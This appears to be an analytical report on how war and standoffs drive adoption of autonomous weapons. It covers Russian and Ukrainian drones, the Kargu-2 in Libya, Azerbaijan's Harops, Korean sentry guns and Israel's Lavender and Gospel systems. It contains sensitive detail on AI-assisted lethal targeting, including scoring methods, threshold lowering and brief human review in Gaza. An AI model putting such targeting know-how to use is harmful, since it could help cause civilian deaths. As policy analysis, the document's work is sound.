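The most detailed report of drones flying in a near-autonomous group concerns a Russian model, probably the V2U. In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist described six of them with wings of different colours, which apparently helped them to recognise each other. According to ISW, Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in test groups of two to six. Each carried a 3-kilogram warhead up to 80 kilometres, navigated by the terrain below and reportedly selected its own targets without an operator authorising the strike. If so, Russia was using autonomous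 weapons daily a year before any documented autonomous strike. But specialists can learn more from wreckage about what a drone's parts allow than about what its software did in flight.

In the same month, Ukraine tested the GOGOL-M, a "mother drone" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and releases them near the target. The Ukrainian government said the system could find and strike targets by itself. ISW judged that the real autonomy of both systems was unclear because both were still in trials.

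Drones can also work together while a human controls them. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how a Geran-5 hit a business centre in Kyiv in September 2026. A second jet drone circled nearly three kilometres above and relayed the radio signal, so that a distant operator could watch the video and steer. This mesh network, in which each drone relays signals for the others, extended the operator's reach into a heavily jammed city and made autonomy less necessary.

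### The "Terminator mode" claim

The first attack without human approval may have taken place around the middle of 2024 at Chasiv Yar, a town in eastern Ukraine. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), a report on 10 June 2026 said that Ukrainian forces had switched ten drones there to a "Terminator mode". The drones reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard software and killed Russian soldiers, with no human involved in the decision to attack.

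The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. Kyiv has not confirmed it and has little reason to, as it officially keeps a human in the decision to attack. The number of Russians killed and what the software could recognise are also unknown. Drones that cut their links may leave no video or operator's log, so the claim would be hard to check now. There is reason for caution because a developer gains attention from being first, but the story is technically plausible. ISW's description of the Russian drone suggests that similar functions were feasible a year later.

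Even if the story is true, it describes a test with ten drones, which would not count as fielding by the Pentagon's standard. Later events also suggest that the test changed little. The CSIS study was published after the supposed date of the test, and its many Ukrainian interviewees described a system in which humans decided whether to attack. Ukraine spent the following year expanding its production of fibre-optic drones. If the mode had worked well enough for ordinary brigades, an army so short of infantry would probably have used it widely, and there should be more evidence than one developer's account.

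### Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *The New York Times* reported in August that experimental software had chosen the target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) attributes this to Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage.

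The investigators found a small Nvidia computer inside the drone. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that its object-recognition code was readable because the Russians had not encrypted it. The developers had trained it to recognise gas tanks, according to *שליחות AI קטלנית* (2026), a report by the Israeli news site Walla. Gas tanks are a class of object, so a drone that selects one on its own meets both the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon and the one under discussion in Geneva. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) says that the drone struck a wall and exploded before reaching its target.

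This is better evidence than the Chasiv Yar claim because specialists examined the computer and its code. However, the news accounts all go back to the same newspaper report, so they do not confirm each other. The code also can't fully show what the operators knew. The specialists concluded that the drone had chosen its own target, but if the operators had sent it to attack that particular petrol station, the software only helped it hit a target that people had already chosen. Dubow calls the strike possibly the first in which a Russian drone relied entirely on onboard AI, and the "possibly" is needed, given what ISW had reported a year earlier.

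The attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 was much larger. Russia launched 35 jet drones during the day, nearly all of them at the capital, according to *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10, including 16-year-old* (Heins, 2026). Most appeared to be Geran-5s. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said that two sets of jammers protected the city, one blocking satellite navigation and the other radio control. A Shahed-type drone that loses its operator normally searches for a target until it runs out of fuel, he explains in *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026), but these drones were programmed differently and struck more or less anywhere, relying on their own guidance.

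If Beskrestnov is right, the Geran drone is the clearest example in this war of how jamming can lead a military to replace human operators with software. In February 2026 SpaceX blocked the Starlink terminals that Russian forces had been using without permission. According to Moroziuk, Russia then switched to mesh radios, which still let an operator fly the drone. By December, about ten months after the Starlink block, Ukrainian jammers had disrupted the radios over Kyiv, and software took over. But Russia turned to autonomy only as a last resort, and the drones seem to have become less accurate with it. Russia might well go back to human pilots as soon as it finds a link that works.

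A drone that strikes "anywhere" has selected a target if its software recognises a building and dives at it, even if it chooses badly, but not if it simply comes down when its link fails. The damage on the ground may look the same in both cases. Beskrestnov speaks of onboard "target acquisition", which suggests the first. Skuratov (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, summarises a *Financial Times* report that Russia increasingly uses AI target detection over Kyiv to get around jamming. That report also quotes Beskrestnov, so it adds only limited support for that reading.

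Stepanenko, a Russia analyst at ISW, told Euromaidan Press earlier in the year that drones on both sides still lacked automatic decision-making. After the attacks in Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, that is probably no longer true. The attacks are weaker evidence against the developers who doubted that such drones could find the right target, because one ended at a wall and in the other the drones hit apartment blocks, an opera house and an embassy.

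Russia may be using the attacks partly to improve the software. Kryzhanivska cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted about 60 to 65 jet drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. Drones are easier to shoot down by day, but cameras work better in daylight, and residents post videos that show where each drone landed. Luzghin infers from this pattern that Russia is using the city as a test range, though an intent to terrorise the population would also explain much of it. Nobody outside the Russian military knows how many of the drones chose their own targets, since some Geran-5s still fly with a pilot watching the screen.

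## Nagorno-Karabakh, Libya and the Korean border

Ukraine has faced the threat of attack and actual fighting at the same time, so its experience can't show which speeds up the adoption of autonomous weapons. Other conflicts separate the two better. South Korea has faced a hostile army across a fortified border since 1953, with little fighting. Azerbaijan spent 26 years in a standoff with Armenia, interrupted by short clashes, before fighting a 44-day war in 2020. In Libya, a government with few modern weapons fought using a foreign sponsor's weapons.

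### What Azerbaijan owned before the war

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region of Azerbaijan that ethnic Armenian forces held, along with surrounding districts, after a war that ended in 1994. Azerbaijan wanted the land back and used oil revenue to pay for the preparations. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* lists three kinds of Israeli loitering munition that Azerbaijan bought, based on arms-transfer records: about 50 Harops in 2014–2016, then about 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers in 2016–2019. Azerbaijan thus had about 230 loitering munitions before the war began on 27 September 2020. Its defence minister did not announce plans to buy the Turkish TB2, the remotely piloted drone that became the war's best-known weapon, until June 2020.

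Israel designed the Harop as a successor to its radar-hunting Harpy, not for this war, and gave it cameras that let an operator attack other targets too. It weighs 135 kilograms, can fly 200 kilometres and can stay in the air for up to nine hours. Azerbaijan first used it in combat in April 2016, during four days of fighting. One Harop reportedly hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers and killed seven people.

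Azerbaijan made these purchases one to six years before the 2020 war, so the war can't have caused them. Earlier fighting may still have played a part, because about 180 of the 230 munitions were ordered in 2016 or later, and four days of clashes in April 2016 had just shown Azerbaijan what a Harop could do. But the dates are too imprecise to show whether the Orbiter and SkyStriker orders came before or after the clashes, and Azerbaijan had already started buying Harops by then. The expectation of a war explains the purchases as a whole better than any particular battle does.

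This standoff also differed from Korea's because Azerbaijan planned to retake the territory. A government that intends to attack can choose the date and buy what it needs beforehand. Azerbaijan went to war partly because it had the weapons, whereas the usual argument is that war leads states to adopt them.

### Who chose the Harop's targets

Azerbaijan seems to have aimed its loitering munitions first at Armenian radars and air-defence launchers. Later it also used them against artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. In one operation, it reportedly converted old Antonov An-2 biplanes to fly without crews and sent them towards Armenian air defences as bait. When the radars switched on to track the biplanes, Harop loitering munitions detected the signals and dived at the radars.

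Whether this made the Harop an autonomous weapon depends on how its operators used it. If they launched it towards an area and let it home in on whichever radar switched on, it worked just like a Harpy. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, says an operator picks the target on a video image and can call off the attack. Some analysts say the Harop homes in on radars autonomously. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* suggests that both may be right, with the weapon able to attack alone but a human normally in control.

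The other two types are also hard to judge. A photograph from October 2020 appears to show a crashed Orbiter 1K, but reports that Azerbaijan used the SkyStriker remain unconfirmed. Elbit, which makes the SkyStriker, calls it "fully autonomous" but also says it strikes targets an operator has designated, which would make it semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

Azerbaijan probably had little need for more autonomy. Its defence ministry posted strike videos daily and showed them on big screens in Baku. Many came from the drones' own cameras, so at least those video links were working. The ministry presumably didn't publish its failures, but Armenian jamming clearly did not force Azerbaijan to let software take over, whereas Ukrainian jamming apparently forced Russia to do so over Kyiv.

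The videos also make it hard to measure what the munitions achieved. Open-source researchers have used such images to list destroyed Armenian tanks, artillery, rocket launchers, air-defence systems and trucks, but the images generally don't show which type of loitering munition was responsible. About 4,000 Armenian soldiers died in the war, and nobody knows how many of them were killed by drones. Counts based on video will tend to overstate the share of losses drones caused, because drones, unlike howitzers, film their own attacks.

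### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim about an autonomous weapon in combat comes from part of one paragraph in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country. On 27 March 2020, Libya's UN-recognised government announced a Turkish-backed offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander from the east who had been besieging Tripoli. The Panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were then "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It said these systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

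The Kargu-2 is a Turkish loitering munition with four rotors. It weighs 7 kilograms and can fly for 30 minutes, up to 10 kilometres from its operator. The Panel's words fall far short of establishing that a drone hunted people by itself, though many news outlets reported them as the first such case.

The Panel's use of "or" leaves unclear whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone hit any given convoy. The Panel also described how the weapon was programmed, but did not say that its crew used it that way in a particular attack. Even an attack without a data link need not be autonomous. In a 2018 video, the manufacturer, STM, advertised a mode in which the operator enters the target's coordinates and the drone flies there unaided, so a human has chosen the target. The word "find" suggests that the Panel meant the drone searched for targets, but the Panel did not describe such a search.

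The Panel also did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, as Al-Monitor (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) both pointed out. Some of the confusion comes from the next paragraph of the Panel's report, which mentions "significant casualties". A Verge article quoted in the ICRC's online casebook took this to mean casualties among Haftar's forces. In the Panel's text, the phrase refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, so the casualties were vehicles and launchers, though their crews may well have died too.

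The evidence behind the claim is also thin. The Panel's account of the campaign drew on confidential military sources, UN reporting, think-tank articles and social media, and its annex on the Kargu-2 is an infographic. Its list of embargo violations says the Kargu-2 transfer was identified on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began. The weapon could still have been used in March, since it can arrive long before an investigator notices it, but the list can't confirm the earlier date.

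STM's chief executive denied the story in June 2021, saying that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. Before the Panel's report, however, the company had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", and afterwards it dropped the word "autonomous" from its description of the weapon. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* concludes that probably only the wording changed, not the technology. STM had reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy when it was looking for buyers and to play it down after the bad publicity, so neither description establishes what happened in Libya.

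The same list includes a weapon that can more fairly be called autonomous, the Israeli Harpy. On 6 April 2020, the Panel identified the transfer of one to the government's side. Turkey had bought Harpys about twenty years earlier, but the Panel named no country as responsible for this transfer. The entry does not show that anyone launched the Harpy, although it is designed to attack radars and Haftar's Pantsir batteries used radar. The entry attracted far less attention than the Kargu-2.

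The war in Libya did not produce the Kargu-2, even if the most dramatic version of the story about its use there is true. Turkish forces had used the weapon since 2018 and had deployed it along the border with Syria. Turkey signed a military agreement with the Libyan government in November 2019, and the offensive began four months later. A sponsor can supply a finished weapon to a war very quickly, but the speed of supply is little indication of how long the weapon took to develop.

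The Kargu-2's origin is stronger evidence that regional conflicts drive adoption. STM designed the drone for counter-terrorism operations, and Turkey had been fighting Kurdish militants for decades. That conflict may therefore have created the demand for the Kargu-2, although the drone became famous for its use in Libya.

### Two sentry guns in Korea

A demilitarised zone (DMZ) about 250 kilometres long and four wide has separated North and South Korea since the armistice of 1953. Guarding it takes many soldiers, most of whom see no enemy for months. Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1 for the South Korean government to take over some of this work. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) describes its low-light camera, built-in machine gun, and software that told people from animals and objects. Years before anyone put image recognition on an FPV drone, the SGR-A1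 had most of the parts of an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition.

Deploying it proved harder. The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* (2007) reported in March that the guns would be in place later that year. But according to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008), South Korea halted its plan to replace guards with sensors and armed robots after a year-long test in which the sensors could not reliably detect refugees or North Korean soldiers trying to cross. Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010) reported in July that the army had installed one robot at a guard post in the central part of the zone. It cost 400 million won, about $330,000, and the ministry planned to buy more only if the trial succeeded.

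The South Korean company DoDAAM made a second gun turret, the Super aEgis II, which carries a heavy machine gun or an automatic grenade launcher. StrategyPage (2011) reported that South Korea was installing the turrets along the border, with day cameras that could spot a person at 3,000 metres and thermal cameras that could do so at 2,200 metres. It didn't report how many, so the single unit of 2010 remains the only specific count in these reports. Writing about killer robots often describes such guns as "deployed on the border", which may therefore mean one trial gun or a long line of them.

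Both guns seem to have needed a person's permission to fire. Human Rights Watch (2012) described the SGR-A1 as able to shoot "if a human grants the command", and StrategyPage said that human operators decided whether the Super aEgis II could fire. DoDAAM told the BBC in 2015 that the first version of the Super aEgis II could fire by itself, but that customers, fearing it would make a mistake, had asked for safeguards. The safeguards required an operator to enter a password and approve the shot.

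Reports about the SGR-A1 are inconsistent. Stanford CIS's *The South Korean Sentry* concludes that outsiders can't be sure whether the gun had an autonomous mode, and that neither Samsung Techwin nor South Korea could have admitted it if it did. It quotes the robotics campaigner Peter Asaro, who said that the South Koreans "got a lot of bad press" about killer robots on their border. Like STM, the company and the government had a reason to stress human control regardless of what the gun could do.

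### Why the guns stayed under human control

Cost was probably not the obstacle. One gun every two kilometres would have required about 125 guns, costing roughly $41 million at the 2010 price. Ten times as many, to cover hills and valleys, would have cost about $410 million, less than 2 per cent of South Korea's defence budget that year.

A sentry gun also doesn't face most of the pressures that push drones towards autonomy. It doesn't move, so a buried cable can connect it to its operator and jamming hardly matters. The operator usually has time to decide whether to fire. The thermal camera of the Super aEgis II can detect a person at 2,200 metres, a distance that takes about 26 minutes to walk at 5 kilometres an hour, whereas the operator of a ship's gun has only seconds to respond to a missile. Only a mass attack, with hundreds of people crossing at once, would overwhelm the human operators,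 and none has happened since the armistice.

False alarms are a further reason for restraint, because real intruders are so rare. The figures in this table are invented, and are for hypothetical software that flags 99 per cent of enemy soldiers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else that moves.

| | Quiet border | Battlefield |
|---|---|---|
| Moving objects the camera sees | 10,000 | 10,000 |
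| Enemy soldiers among them | 10 | 5,000 |
| Enemy soldiers it flags | About 10 | 4,950 |
| Other objects it flags | About 100 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 9% | 99% |

On the quiet border, ten out of eleven alarms are false, set off by deer, refugees or the army's own patrols. If the gun fired by itself, it would shoot at about 100 wrong targets for every 10 right ones. If an operator checks each alarm first, the same errors only waste some time. On the battlefield, the same software looks very accurate. It would do worse in a real battle than in the table, because the enemy hides and friendly soldiers look much like hostile ones. Even so, an army in heavy fighting has more reason than a border guard to think its software is good enough.

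A mistaken shot could also do more harm on the border than in a battle. Killing a defector, or a North Korean patrol on its own side of the line, might start the war that the gun is supposed to deter. This risk is much smaller for an army already at war.

RUSI judges that military advances in autonomy depend more on will and ethics than on overcoming technical hurdles. The Super aEgis II fits that view, since its makers added a human operator to a gun that could already fire on its own. The SGR-A1 in 2007 is a counterexample if the reports of its failed test are right. South Korea seems to have had a technical problem at first, then a political reason for caution once the sensors improved.

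### A shrinking army and more cameras

South Korea is short of soldiers because it has fewer young men, not because of casualties. Official figures show that the number of 20-year-old men available for service fell from 332,000 in 2019 to 257,000 in 2022, and the defence ministry expects it to reach about 120,000 in 2043 (송 (2026), in *[군대가 바뀐다①]병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*). Health checks and other forms of service will reduce the number of conscripts further. The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026) reports 220,000 conscripts in 2025 and a projected 160,000 or so in the coming years.

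The ministry plans to cut the guards near the border from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040, replacing many of them with AI surveillance (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back said it was "physically impossible" to keep lining troops up along the fence. Under the plan, software will detect unusual activity and mobile troops will respond. 송 notes that 6,000 is a target, and that the military will review each stage before making further cuts.

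The plan automates detection and leaves the shooting to soldiers. That is less autonomy than the guns of 2007 seemed to offer, even though image-recognition software is now far better. In January 2024, South Korea's procurement agency announced AI image analysis that could tell a person from wildlife, according to Daum's *South Korean military to integrate AI in frontline surveillance*. The makers of the SGR-A1 had advertised much the same ability 17 years earlier. Dominguez and Cazalet's undated *South Korea to deploy rail-mounted robot, AI-based surveillance systems* describes a robot on rails and a system that analyses video and sound. The agency was buying both through a fast-track programme, so South Korea can buy surveillance equipment quickly.

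Some of the delay is organisational. Brigades in front-line divisions currently take turns guarding the border. Hwang (2026) reports in *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* that the army will set up the first two dedicated guard units on 1 October 2027 and assess them before creating larger ones. This reorganisation belongs to the last stage of adoption, but the equipment may not be ready by then. The Asia Business Daily reported in April 2026 that the ministry was badly short of the processors that such AI systems need, and had no centre to house more of them.

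Even unarmed robots face obstacles on the Korean border. After a North Korean landmine injured three South Korean soldiers in the DMZ on 21 September 2026, the army chief of staff, Kim Gyu-ha, proposed sending in robots and drones instead. *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (Bahk, 2026) reports that Kim also warned that a robot might stray across the demarcation line and set off an incident. The zone is subject to the armistice, so the army is discussing the idea with the United Nations Command and wants thorough testing first. Ukrainian brigades do not have to protect an armistice when they try ground robots.

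South Korea is adopting drones faster than it is carrying out its border plan. It intends to have more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones by 2030 and to field a long-range attack drone, K-LUCAS, before then. K-LUCAS is named after an American drone modelled on Iran's Shahed, which became widely known through its use in Ukraine. Asharq Al-Awsat's *SKorea Says to Train 500,000 'Drone Warriors' to Counter NKorea* (2026) describes a plan to train half a million soldiers to use drones. Harper's *American Army forces in South Korea adapting to new drone threats* (2026) reports that American forces in the country are also studying the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East. The sentry guns predate those wars and are good evidence of what a standoff alone could produce in 2007, but the drone programme came after them, so Korea no longer offers such evidence in 2026.

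### The same threat on both sides

Rivals face roughly the same war or standoff, so differences between their weapons need another explanation. Armenia had as much reason as Azerbaijan to prepare, and it built its own loitering munition, the HRESH, which had little apparent effect in 2020. Azerbaijan had more money and a foreign supplier with working products. North Korea has lived with the same border as South Korea but had no electronics company like Samsung to build a sentry gun. It also had less need for one because its army was much larger. These comparisons support the argument that supply and capacity decide who gets autonomous weapons, at least among states that already feel threatened.

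The threat still mattered. South Korea would hardly have paid for an armed robot to watch a peaceful border, and few other countries with good electronics companies built one. The standoff created demand that local industry met without a war. But it gave South Korea no reason to let the gun fire on its own, since the operator had a reliable link, plenty of time and a strong fear of mistakes.

The 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh lasted only 44 days, which was too short to produce much that was new. Russia, by comparison, needed more than a year of war in Ukraine before it fielded terminal guidance on the Lancet-3. Azerbaijan did use old equipment in new ways, as with the converted biplanes, but the Harops they worked with were several years old, and most of what surprised foreign observers was already in its arsenal.

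The surprise may have mattered more to other countries than to the two at war. The number of states producing loitering munitions rose from fewer than 10 in 2017 to almost 24 by mid-2022, according to a count by Daniel Gettinger cited in a summary of *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*. The war probably encouraged some of them, since CNAS describes the sudden interest after 2020. But the count starts three years before the war and ends after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it can't show how many new producers were responding to Azerbaijan's victory.

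## Israel's targeting systems and the war in Gaza

Israel built the loitering munitions that Azerbaijan used in 2020, but the most controversial Israeli systems since then have been the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender, which recommend targets but do not fire weapons. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used these decision-support systems in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The IDF had fought several earlier wars there and already had software for finding targets, so comparing its record before and after that date can help show whether war leads an army to adopt new technology or to loosen its rules for technology it already has.

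### From phone records to a bomb

The Gospel recommends buildings as targets, while Lavender recommends people. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reports that the software analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and lists features that might raise a score, such as changing phones every few months or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

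Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, call the method "positive-unlabeled learning". The classifier trains on a list of confirmed militants and a large population whose status nobody has checked, whereas most classifiers would train on confirmed examples of both militants and civilians. It learns what distinguishes the confirmed militants, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. A score of 80 therefore does not mean an 80 per cent chance of being a militant unless someone has tested the scores against known cases.

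The method also assumes that unknown militants resemble known ones. One of Abraham's sources, a senior officer called B., said that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked the junior operatives it now wanted to find. Another source said the training data included civil defence workers, which would raise the scores of civilians who used their phones in similar ways.

Officers set a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target. A person then checked the name. Tracking software called "Where's Daddy?" sent an alert when the target entered the family home. The army estimated how many civilians were inside, chose a bomb and sent an aircraft.

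A person orders each attack, so neither system is an autonomous weapon. But like the American system Maven, they can do much of the target selection, especially if an officer approves a name in seconds without seeing the reasons for it.

In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the IDF instead calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. This account is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. According to Abraham, who obtained footage, the officer described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants and ranked the results. The officer also said that people make the final decisions, which is consistent with the IDF's narrower claim that AI has never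 selected targets independently.

### What the army had by 2021

The IDF created a Targets Administrative Division in 2019, with hundreds of staff, to produce targets faster with AI. It used the division's software in the 11-day war in Gaza in May 2021. Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff during that war, later said the machine had generated 100 new targets a day, whereas the army had sometimes produced only 50 a year in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, quotes these figures from an interview in the Israeli press. The comparison is between a wartime peak and slow years, and the figures don't show how many of the new targets were sound. The *Jerusalem Post* reported in 2021 that Israel had won its first "AI war", according to The Conversation.

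Lavender is harder to date. Abraham writes that the army developed it to create human targets "in the current war", but also that the army had previously used its lists only as an aid. According to the Tel Aviv lecture, the army first used a similar machine in May 2021, and it found Hamas missile-squad commanders. Lavender may be that machine under another name, or a later version of it. Either way, the army could score people by their likeness to known militants more than two years before October 2023.

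The war that began that month therefore can't have led to the basic technology, although earlier wars may have. Intelligence sources told +972 that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks of fighting in 2014. An army that expected to fight in Gaza again had an obvious reason to look for a faster way to produce targets. The expectation of another regional war seems to explain the 2019 division better than great-power rivalry does.

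### The number of targets

The figures for targets struck come mainly from the IDF, as +972 reports them. The daily rates follow by division.

| War in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | About 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

In 2021 the IDF had its new software but struck fewer targets per day than in 2008–09 or 2012. The rate then tripled in 2023. So having the software did not by itself lead to more bombing, although the army's aims were more limited in 2021, and it may not have counted targets the same way in every war.

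The fastest bombing also came too early for Lavender to explain it. The IDF struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, or 537 a day, and about 410 a day over the next 30. According to Abraham's sources, officers received general permission to adopt Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war. Half the targets in the first five days were what the army calls "power targets", such as residential towers, banks and government offices. Finding such buildings does not require scoring 2.3 million people, as Lavender does. +972's sources said attacks on power targets were meant mainly to make civilians put pressure on Hamas.

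*Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) gives the software a larger role. It retells a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. Halevi replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel argues that AI then provided the targets that the government wanted but the army's procedures could not supply.

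This is plausible for the weeks that followed. At 429 strikes a day, the army would have used up a list of 5,000 targets in 12 days, and it had run short in earlier wars at less than half that rate. But Halevi's reply referred to "approved" targets, and earlier in 2023 the officer in charge of the target bank had told the *Jerusalem Post* that AI let the army generate targets faster than it could attack them. If both accounts are right, the army lacked approvals more than suggested targets, and new software would not have solved that problem unless someone also made approval easier.

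### Twenty seconds per name

Before the war, an officer who wanted permission to kill someone at home had to cross-check evidence of the person's rank, find their address and contact details, and work out when they were home. According to Abraham's sources, officers could do this because the list contained only a few dozen senior commanders. After 7 October, the army decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was a legitimate target at home, whatever their rank. Lavender eventually marked as many as 37,000 people.

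B. described spending about 20 seconds on each junior target, mostly checking that the voice on the phone was a man's. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the military wings have no female members. The check could not detect a civilian man listed by mistake. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else.

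At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. If a proper investigation took an officer one full day, a figure chosen only for comparison, the same list would occupy 100 officers for more than a year. An army that wanted to bomb thousands of junior militants within weeks could not have investigated each one in the old way.

The officers who relied on Lavender's lists had some evidence that the lists were accurate. Intelligence staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The sample was large enough, since a random sample of 300 would put the true figure between roughly 87 and 93 per cent. But Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so people affiliated with it were not necessarily fighters. Even when a name was correct, a strike could hit the wrong person if someone else was carrying the phone.

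The result also applied only to the threshold in use at the time. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the threshold, and the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. In a hypothetical case, a list of 20,000 names that is 90 per cent accurate contains 2,000 errors. If officers lower the threshold and add 17,000 names, only half of them correct, the list has 10,500 errors and its accuracy falls to 72 per cent, though the old sample would still give an estimate of 90 per cent.

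The actual figures give some reason to suspect that accuracy fell. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 were militants, Lavender had correctly identified 33,300. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, and Islamic Jihad had several thousand more. The software would therefore have had to find nearly every militant Israel believed to exist. Either it did, or Israel's estimate was too low, or the full list of 37,000 was less accurate than the sample.

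The IDF denies that review was so brief. It said in a 2024 statement that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful to attack. Abraham's sources did not say that the software acted alone, and B. said that a strike still depended on an assessment of expected civilian deaths. The dispute is therefore about what analysts did when they reviewed a target, which the written directives can't settle. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds that the evidence suggests the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but notes that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

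### Permitted civilian deaths

Israel's limits on killing civilians had shifted from war to war long before it had these systems. In 2002, the air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's military wing, and killed 16 other people, at least 11 of them children. The next year, after the outcry, it used a quarter-ton bomb on a meeting of Hamas leaders, and they escaped. By 2008–09 it was attacking the homes of senior Hamas figures after warning the families. In 2014 it bombed family homes much more often, and +972 reports that 606 people died in such attacks, about a quarter of the civilians killed in that war.

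Abraham's sources said the army had previously permitted no civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant. Two of them said the limit rose to 15 or 20 in the first weeks after October 2023. They also said the army approved several attacks on senior commanders that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians. B. said the limit for junior militants fell to five for a time, which made attacks "really difficult" because the whole family was often at home. The army then raised the limit again. Three sources said the air force used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save the more expensive guided ones.

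The Israeli air force has confirmed part of this change. Its chief of staff, Omer Tishler, told reporters in October 2023 that the IDF no longer fired a warning shot at a roof "where there is an enemy". The IDF nevertheless says its legal policy did not change during the war. Both statements can be true, because an army can keep its interpretation of the law while relaxing the stricter limits it had set for itself.

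UN figures in +972's report also fit the officers' accounts. By 11 November 2023, at least 312 families in Gaza had lost ten or more members, compared with 20 in the entire 2014 war. The higher death toll explains only part of this increase, because the rate also rose, from roughly 9 such families per thousand deaths in 2014, when about 2,250 Palestinians died, to about 28 in 2023. More bombing of occupied homes would produce this pattern, but so would displacement, because relatives who had fled their own homes were crowding together in others.

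The argument resumed in September 2026, when *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary based on three years of interviews with 24 soldiers, opened at the Venice film festival. Its title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Some of the testimony had already appeared in Abraham's articles, so the film does not independently confirm them. According to Shapiro (2026), in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*, the film alleges that commanders approved a strike they expected to kill about 500 civilians, and that the fixed limits on civilian deaths were 20 for a junior operative and 200 for a senior commander.

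*Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) prints the IDF's seven-point rebuttal of 1 October. The IDF said it had never approved a strike expected to kill close to 500 civilians, and that its directives had never automatically authorised attacks up to a fixed number of civilian deaths. It also said that the interviewees, as intelligence staff, had seen only the early stages of a longer process. This last objection is fair when an analyst describes what a commander decided, but it is weaker against A., one of Abraham's 2024 sources, who had served in a target operations room and said that the limit of 20 applied without special permission.

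*NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* (Zlochin, 2026) argues that the film presents a system for minimising casualties as deliberate mass killing. A limit of 20 civilian deaths forbids a strike expected to kill 25, and B. found that the lower limit stopped attacks. But an army that raises its limit from zero to 20 allows many attacks it would once have refused, so whether the limit protects civilians depends on what it replaced.

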